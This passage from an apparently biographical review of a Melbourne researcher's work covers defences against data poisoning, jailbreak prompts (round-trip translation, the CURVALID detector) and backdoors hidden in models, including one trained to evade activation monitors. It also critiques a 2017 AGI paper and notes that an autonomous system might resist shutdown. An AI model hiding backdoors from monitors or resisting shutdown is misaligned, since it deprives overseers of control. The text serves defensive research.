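Under this rule, an example a tenth of the way up the scale keeps 56% of its weight, and one halfway up keeps only 13%. Many clean examples lose influence too, but the group found that regression data often contains enough repetition to make up for the loss.

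They tested both versions with up to 20% of the training data poisoned. They compared them with TRIM, an earlier defence against poisoning that repeatedly drops the examples with the largest errors, and with RANSAC and Huber regression, two older methods for handling accidental outliers. The table shows how each method changed the average squared error under the stronger of two attacks, compared with regression without a defence. Negative numbers mean the error was lower.

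| Method | House prices (274 features) | Radio sources (111) | Loan rates (88) | Power grid (12) | Computer hardware (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-LID, attack known | −87.3% | −20.5% | −7.5% | −4.3% | −80.6% |
| N-LID, attack unknown | −66.8% | +0.3% | −12.2% | −2.8% | −76.1% |
| TRIM | −38.1% | +31.8% | −1.6% | −6.7% | −86.2% |
| RANSAC | +53.3% | +20.4% | +33.4% | −5.9% | −70.2% |
| Huber | +99.8% | +28.6% | +22.2% | −7.2% | −35.6% |

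The older methods made results worse on the three datasets with many features. N-LID did best on these, but not on the other two. Weerasinghe and colleagues explain that LID can vary only a little in data with few features, so the values of clean and poisoned examples overlap.

The radio data came from a simulated surveillance network that rated how likely each transmitter was to be hostile. With 20% of the data poisoned and no defence, the attack changed the ratings of 45.5% of the transmitters by at least a tenth. With the version of N-LID that used knowledge of the attack, no rating rose by more than a tenth.

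The simulated attacker knew the clean training data and the learning algorithm's settings, but designed the attack for regression without the defence. An attacker who knew about N-LID might add poisoned examples in groups, spaced so that their LID values match those around them. Smaller changes to each example would also be harder to notice, though they would probably do less damage. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) reports that stealthy attacks can get past defences for regression.

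By then, the group's analysis included the attacker's choices. *Closing the BIG-LID* (Weerasinghe, Abraham and colleagues, 2021) treated the poisoning of nonlinear regression as a Stackelberg game. Its defence first finds the examples that most influence the model's error on separate validation data. It then uses LID over several rounds to judge which examples are poisoned, and suppresses their influence. The paper reported better results than a range of recent defences. Starting with influence is sensible because a poisoned example must affect the model to do harm, so an attacker cannot easily hide that effect.

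### Detecting and disarming harmful prompts

Large language models, which generate text in response to a prompt, are vulnerable to another kind of adversarial input. Developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but a "jailbreak" prompt can disguise such a request, for example as part of a story. Leckie worked on two defences with Canaan Yung, a student at Melbourne.

In *Round Trip Translation Defence against Large Language Model Jailbreaking Attacks*, Yung, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2024) proposed translating each prompt through three non-Indo-European languages and back into English. Translation tends to replace unusual wording with common terms, which can make a harmful request easier for the model to recognise. The translated prompts were 6–7% shorter and had almost 20% fewer words outside a list of 3,000 common English words. The paper appeared in conference proceedings in 2025.

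The main test used PAIR, an attack in which one language model writes jailbreak prompts for another. The translations reduced the attack's success rate against the model Vicuna from 98% to 26%. They stopped about 70% of the attacks that had previously worked across Vicuna, GPT-4, Llama 2 and PaLM 2, but only about 40% of attacks using altered maths problems designed to make GPT-4 give wrong answers.

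The defence also damages ordinary prompts. GPT-4 solved 435 of 500 school maths problems in their original wording but only 357 after translation, a loss of almost a fifth of its correct answers. Yung and colleagues called this impact low, but it is large for a filter that processes every prompt. They used only Google Translate and tested only English prompts.

*Lost In Translation* (2023) found that translating text into another language and back reduced the performance of six earlier text attacks by 66% on average, but that attackers who expected this defence could prepare text to survive it.

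The second defence leaves the prompt unchanged and tries to detect whether it is adversarial. In *CURVALID*, Yung, Huang and colleagues (2025) first calculated LID for each word, but the values for harmful and ordinary prompts overlapped. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and common words such as articles. The researchers then trained a small neural network to tell four collections of ordinary prompts apart, and calculated LID from the network's internal description of each whole prompt. Adversarial prompts had an average LID of 19.5, compared with 3.5 for ordinary ones.

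CURVALID combines this value with a measure of how sharply meaning changes from one word to the next. The program represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers, and calculates

TextCurv = θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖),

where u and v are the vectors for two consecutive words and θ is the angle between them. The value rises when the angle is wide or the vectors are long, which the group took as a sign that the words carry more meaning. Adversarial prompts scored at least 30% higher on average. A second small network uses both measures to decide whether to block a prompt.

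On 2,519 prompts, CURVALID detected all the adversarial ones and passed 98.4% of the others. It does not use the language model it protects, so the same filter can work with any model. When the group replaced the final network with methods that need no adversarial examples for training, accuracy fell to about 90%. This version is closer to Leckie's earlier anomaly detectors, and the lower figure may be a better guide to performance against unfamiliar attacks.

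The near-perfect score probably overstates how well the filter would work in practice. The ordinary prompts came from four collections and most of the adversarial ones from four others, so the program may have partly learned to recognise each collection's style. False alarms would also be a problem, as they are in network security. If one prompt in 1,000 were adversarial, the filter would block about 16 harmless prompts for each attack. An attacker who knew the method could also try to write harmful requests in the style of ordinary questions.

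*GeoDetect* (2026), another of Leckie's joint papers, applies geometric detection to models that work with both images and text.

### Detecting anomalies inside a model

An attacker can poison a model's training data to install a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer whenever a particular trigger appears. For example, a model might answer "aeroplane" because an image contains a small checkerboard pattern, rather than because it recognises the wings. The model behaves normally unless the trigger is present, so ordinary tests can easily miss the backdoor.

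*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, introduces a new method for detecting outputs that a model has produced through an unusual internal process. Hugo Lyons Keenan, the first author, is a doctoral student at Melbourne.

Many earlier methods look for unusual patterns in a model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it processes an input. However, an attacker can train the model so that its activations look normal even when the backdoor is active. Keenan and colleagues instead tested whether a new input depends on the same parts of the model as inputs known to be safe:

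1. They collect a small set of trusted inputs that the model handles normally.
2. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.
3. After each change, they measure the model's loss, or error, on every trusted input. For the new input, they measure the loss against the model's own original answer, so they do not need to know the right one.
4. They calculate how closely the losses on the new input and the trusted inputs rise and fall together. A low average correlation suggests an anomaly.

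Suppose four changes to the weights give losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted picture of an aeroplane. A normal new picture might give losses of 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, which have a correlation of 1 with those of the trusted picture. A picture with the checkerboard might give 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, which have a correlation of 0. Changes that weaken the model's ability to recognise wings affect both normal pictures, but the model's classification of the checkerboard picture does not depend on wings.

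The method relies on the attacker's need to keep the backdoor hidden. The backdoor must not disturb the model's normal work, so it should depend mainly on combinations of weights that can change without much effect on ordinary inputs.

Keenan and colleagues tested image models with seven types of backdoor, in most cases with 5% of the training data poisoned. Their score rises when a defence stops the backdoor and falls when the model loses accuracy on clean images. A score of 0.5 means no net benefit, and 1 is perfect. Their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so small amounts of poison remained hard to defend against. Keenan and colleagues chose the alarm threshold that gave the best score, which a defender who does not know the attacks could not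 do.

The results for language models were stronger. In one test, the researchers trained Gemma 2, a model with about 2 billion weights, to reply with hostility whenever the user's biography suggested that they were a software engineer. The new method scored 0.98 on the measure Leung and Leckie had used for network intrusions, where 0.5 is chance, while the best activation-based method scored 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from activation-based detectors, the new method scored 1.00 and the best of the others scored 0.91. That test does not show how well the new method would detect a backdoor designed to evade it.

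The method takes more computation than activation-based detectors, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using a detector that needs less computation first and theirs to check the suspicious cases. It also needs trusted inputs that the model processes normally, which a correct answer alone does not guarantee. Detection declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the backdoor's trigger.

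They used backdoors as a substitute for deceptive or abnormal reasoning that models develop on their own, which researchers cannot reliably produce for study. They hope such methods will eventually help identify alignment failures in advanced AI, where a system does not act as its developers intended. Their evidence so far comes mainly from faults that they or other researchers planted. A fault that arises in ordinary training may not stay separate from the model's normal work, and the method might then miss it.

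## Public statements on general AI and AI assurance

Leckie has published hundreds of papers on particular uses of AI, but very little on where AI as a whole is heading. The clearest statement under his name is a position paper for a 2017 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence. In *Toward the Starting Line*, Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie (2017) argued that AGI research had not yet really begun, and that control systems engineering could help.

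Alpcan, Erfani and Leckie called their paper speculative. It is unclear how much of it is Leckie's work, though all three put their names to the argument. Alpcan is the first author, and the approach comes from his field, electrical engineering. The reference list includes two works by Alpcan and none by Leckie or Erfani.

### Why AGI seemed far away

Alpcan and colleagues contrasted AGI, which they also called strong AI, with "weak AI", meaning programs that solve specific problems after a programmer has supplied the context. By 2017, weak AI had mastered chess, go and poker, and was improving quickly at recognising images and speech. They gave three main reasons why this success would not lead to AGI.

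One problem was that nobody had defined AGI precisely. People wanted machines to be creative, flexible and autonomous, but no one had described these qualities mathematically. Engineers cannot test whether a program is flexible until someone decides how to measure flexibility. Alpcan and colleagues thought that even the question of whether AGI is possible would stay open until researchers knew what they wanted.

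Scientists also knew too little about biological intelligence. They could not explain exactly how a brain stores information, or how such a complex organ develops from a single cell within a few years. Alpcan and colleagues thought researchers would have to discover principles of intelligence equivalent to the aerodynamics that govern both planes and birds. They did not expect AI to copy the brain, just as planes do not fly the same way birds do.

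They argued that incremental work in mainstream AI could not "erode the mountain of AGI" without a good starting point. Reaching that point would take a conceptual leap, and incremental progress would follow. They noted that AGI research had only a few niche conferences and journals, and that most mainstream researchers did not claim human-like understanding for their programs.

The case depends mostly on this last claim. Evolution produced human intelligence without a definition or theory of it, so the lack of both does not prove that trial and error must fail. Alpcan and colleagues preferred deliberate design to waiting for intelligence to emerge, but their preference does not show that emergence is impossible.

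### The proposed route

Control theory studies how to keep a changing system in a desired state. A car's cruise control, for example, measures the speed, compares it with the driver's setting and adjusts the engine. Alpcan and colleagues proposed describing AGI with the same kind of loop, in which the AI is the controller. An actuator carries out the AI's decisions, which change the environment, and an observer sends the result back to the AI.

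In this scheme the AI is embodied, meaning it acts within an environment and responds to it. This does not require a physical body, since a program in a game world also has an environment. Alpcan and colleagues argued that qualities such as autonomy make sense only in relation to an environment.

They drew on dual control, in which a controller has to learn about a system while steering it. Suppose a room's temperature follows

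x(t+1) = x(t) + b·u(t),

where x is the temperature, u is the heater's setting and b is the unknown effect of one unit of heating. The room is at 18 degrees and should be at 20. A controller that guesses b = 1 sets the heater to 2. If the room reaches only 19 degrees, b must be 0.5, and the controller needs another setting of 2. With an imprecise thermometer, a very small adjustment would reveal almost nothing about b, so the controller may do better to act more boldly at first. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, involves a similar choice between using what it knows and finding out more.

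Alpcan and colleagues also wanted to combine symbolic and neural methods. Symbolic programs, like the expert system Leckie helped design in the 1990s, follow explicit rules that people can read, but a purely symbolic system would probably lack flexibility. Neural networks store what they learn as numbers that people cannot easily interpret, so a purely neural system would be hard for engineers to understand and correct. The human brain shows that the two can coexist, since it is a network of neurons that can think in symbols.

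The other proposals are more tentative. One is to build AI from many complex parts, like the cells of an organism, and make it able to keep itself stable. Another is to explore L-systems, sets of rewriting rules from which complicated structures can grow. With the rules A → AB and B → A, for example, A becomes AB, then ABA, then ABAAB. A person designs the rules but does not plan every detail of the result. The paper contains no experiments, and none of its designs is detailed enough to test.

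The control loop nevertheless describes many current AI agents fairly well. A language model selects an action, software tools carry it out on a computer, and the output goes back to the model. This does not mean the paper influenced them, because reinforcement learning already used such loops.

### Evidence from 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human experts' working time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's results, which one can write as

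P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, h is the time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, a model has a 67% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

In August 2025, METR published a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and it added much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) that some capabilities were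 still improving exponentially.

This counts heavily against the claim that incremental research could not make progress towards AGI. Developers achieved these gains largely with bigger neural networks, more data and reinforcement learning, all familiar approaches in 2017. A defender of the paper could reply that the conceptual leap came that same year with the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models. But Alpcan and colleagues gave no test for telling a leap from an ordinary advance, so a defender could count almost any breakthrough as a leap.

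Intelligence may have general principles, as flight does, but engineers have made a lot of progress without knowing them or waiting for a theory of the brain.

The concern about definitions has held up better. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, and is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America reported that in one of METR's tests, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

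Time horizons are an imperfect measure of general intelligence. METR warns that its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and are tidier than most paid work. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes differed little in difficulty for AI. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold. This mainly weakens the early part of the trend, since GPT-5's horizon was already well above 30 minutes.

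Results from workplaces are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of the length of tasks that models can complete with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task length was 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

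Alpcan and colleagues did not consider that AI might speed up AI research. METR investigated this possibility at the AI company Anthropic. According to a summary by the commentator Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot easily judge the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of what was removed could be interpreted in several ways.

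Alpcan and colleagues said that incremental progress would begin once AGI research passed the starting line. By that standard, the research has passed it, though this does not prove that AGI has arrived. AGI is also no longer a niche interest, since companies such as OpenAI openly aim to build it.

### The verdict on risk

The paper deals with the dangers of AGI in a few sentences. Alpcan and colleagues complained of exaggerated claims that thinking machines would soon take over the world, citing the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Citing the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), they wrote that these claims had turned into a "borderline scare campaign" that influenced many non-experts. They concluded from their own arguments that there was "no need to panic when it comes to AGI progress".

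That conclusion is about how soon AGI might come, and the paper hardly addresses whether AGI would be dangerous. Bostrom's book is largely about what could happen if machines became far more capable than people, and how people might keep control of them, so an argument that such machines are a long way off does not answer it.

A long wait for AGI is reassuring only if it leaves enough time to solve the safety problems. Alpcan and colleagues did not estimate how long it would take to build AGI or to make it safe. The evidence from 2026 undermines their reason for calm, but does not settle how dangerous AGI would be.

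Some of their proposals do bear on safety. They wanted AI systems to express their knowledge in a form people can read, so that engineers could stay involved in the design. They also suggested that network security would remain unsolved until computers had more autonomy and some human-like awareness, because malicious people can misuse any tool they can reach. But an autonomous system designed to keep itself stable might treat an attempt to switch it off as a disturbance to correct. The paper does not discuss how people would stop such a system.

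### The AI Assurance Lab

Leckie also works on the more immediate problem of AI assurance, which means testing and documenting whether a system is robust, private, explainable and aware of its limits before people rely on it. The University of Melbourne launched its AI Assurance Lab in 2019 and lists Leckie as theme leader for AI assurance. The lab's other researchers include Bailey, Erfani and Rubinstein.

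On the University of Melbourne website, the lab describes four kinds of testbed for machine-learning models. The examples here are illustrations:

- Explanation testbeds produce reasons that people can understand. If a model rejects a loan application, the explanation might show that the applicant's income mattered most.
- Privacy testbeds try to extract private information from a model, such as whether a particular patient's records were in its training data.
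- Adversarial testbeds create inputs meant to fool a model, such as a road sign with a few carefully placed stickers.
- Variation testbeds try new types of input, such as snowy roads for a car that learned to drive in California.

The lab also assesses whether training data is suitable and whether a model can handle new situations. Its description of adversarial machine learning closely matches Leckie's research, including his work on poisoned training data. But the text has no named author, so it represents the lab's position and may not be Leckie's wording.

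Passing such tests gives limited assurance. If a model handles 300 randomly chosen inputs without a mistake, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 1% of similar inputs. That figure does not cover attacks, because an attacker looks for the rare input that causes a failure.

In the University of Melbourne's *Would you trust an AI Operative in the field?*, Bailey said that many AI systems are more brittle than people realise and that there is no standard way to verify them. The lab therefore breaks assurance down into traits that researchers can improve one at a time. One of these is competence, a system's ability to recognise when an unfamiliar input is beyond it. Bailey called this a very difficult area of research.

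He also described a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. A simple model is harder to fool than a complex one but less accurate. Suppose a complex model is right on 96% of ordinary inputs and 40% of attacked ones, and a simple model is right on 88% and 75%. The simple model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 19% of inputs are attacked. If a successful attack could kill people, the simple model may be the better choice even when attacks are rarer.

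Bailey's remark is a useful rule of thumb, but simplicity does not guarantee safety. The regression models in Leckie's work on data poisoning were much simpler than modern image classifiers, but simulated attacks still did serious damage. The translation defence blocked many jailbreak attacks but made GPT-4 worse at maths.

### Media and policy record

Leckie has author pages at the World Economic Forum and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. Both pages carry the same short biography describing his research interests, and neither lists any articles.

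Leckie discusses his work with Public Transport Victoria in *Data contrasting highlights changing use of city*, an undated University of Melbourne article. He used hourly counts from pedestrian monitors in central Melbourne to see how changes to train, tram and bus services affected where people walked. His method, contrast data mining, compares one year's data with the next and looks for significant differences. The program has to separate these from the effects of the weather and other factors. For example, rain might halve the count at every monitor, while a fall near only one station could reflect a new tram timetable. Leckie said that his team also suggested causes for the changes, which the transport authority could check against other data. He did not discuss the risks of AI in the article.

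No later article or interview has been found in which Leckie gives his own view of AGI, catastrophic risk or AI regulation, though he may have signed open letters or contributed to government submissions that are not part of this record. The closest later statement is in his 2026 paper with Keenan and Erfani, where they hope their detection method will help find alignment failures in advanced AI. The statement includes no estimate of how likely such failures are or how soon AGI might arrive. His research on attacks and assurance does not reveal his view either, because people who disagree about AGI can all want a spam filter or a self-driving car to work safely.
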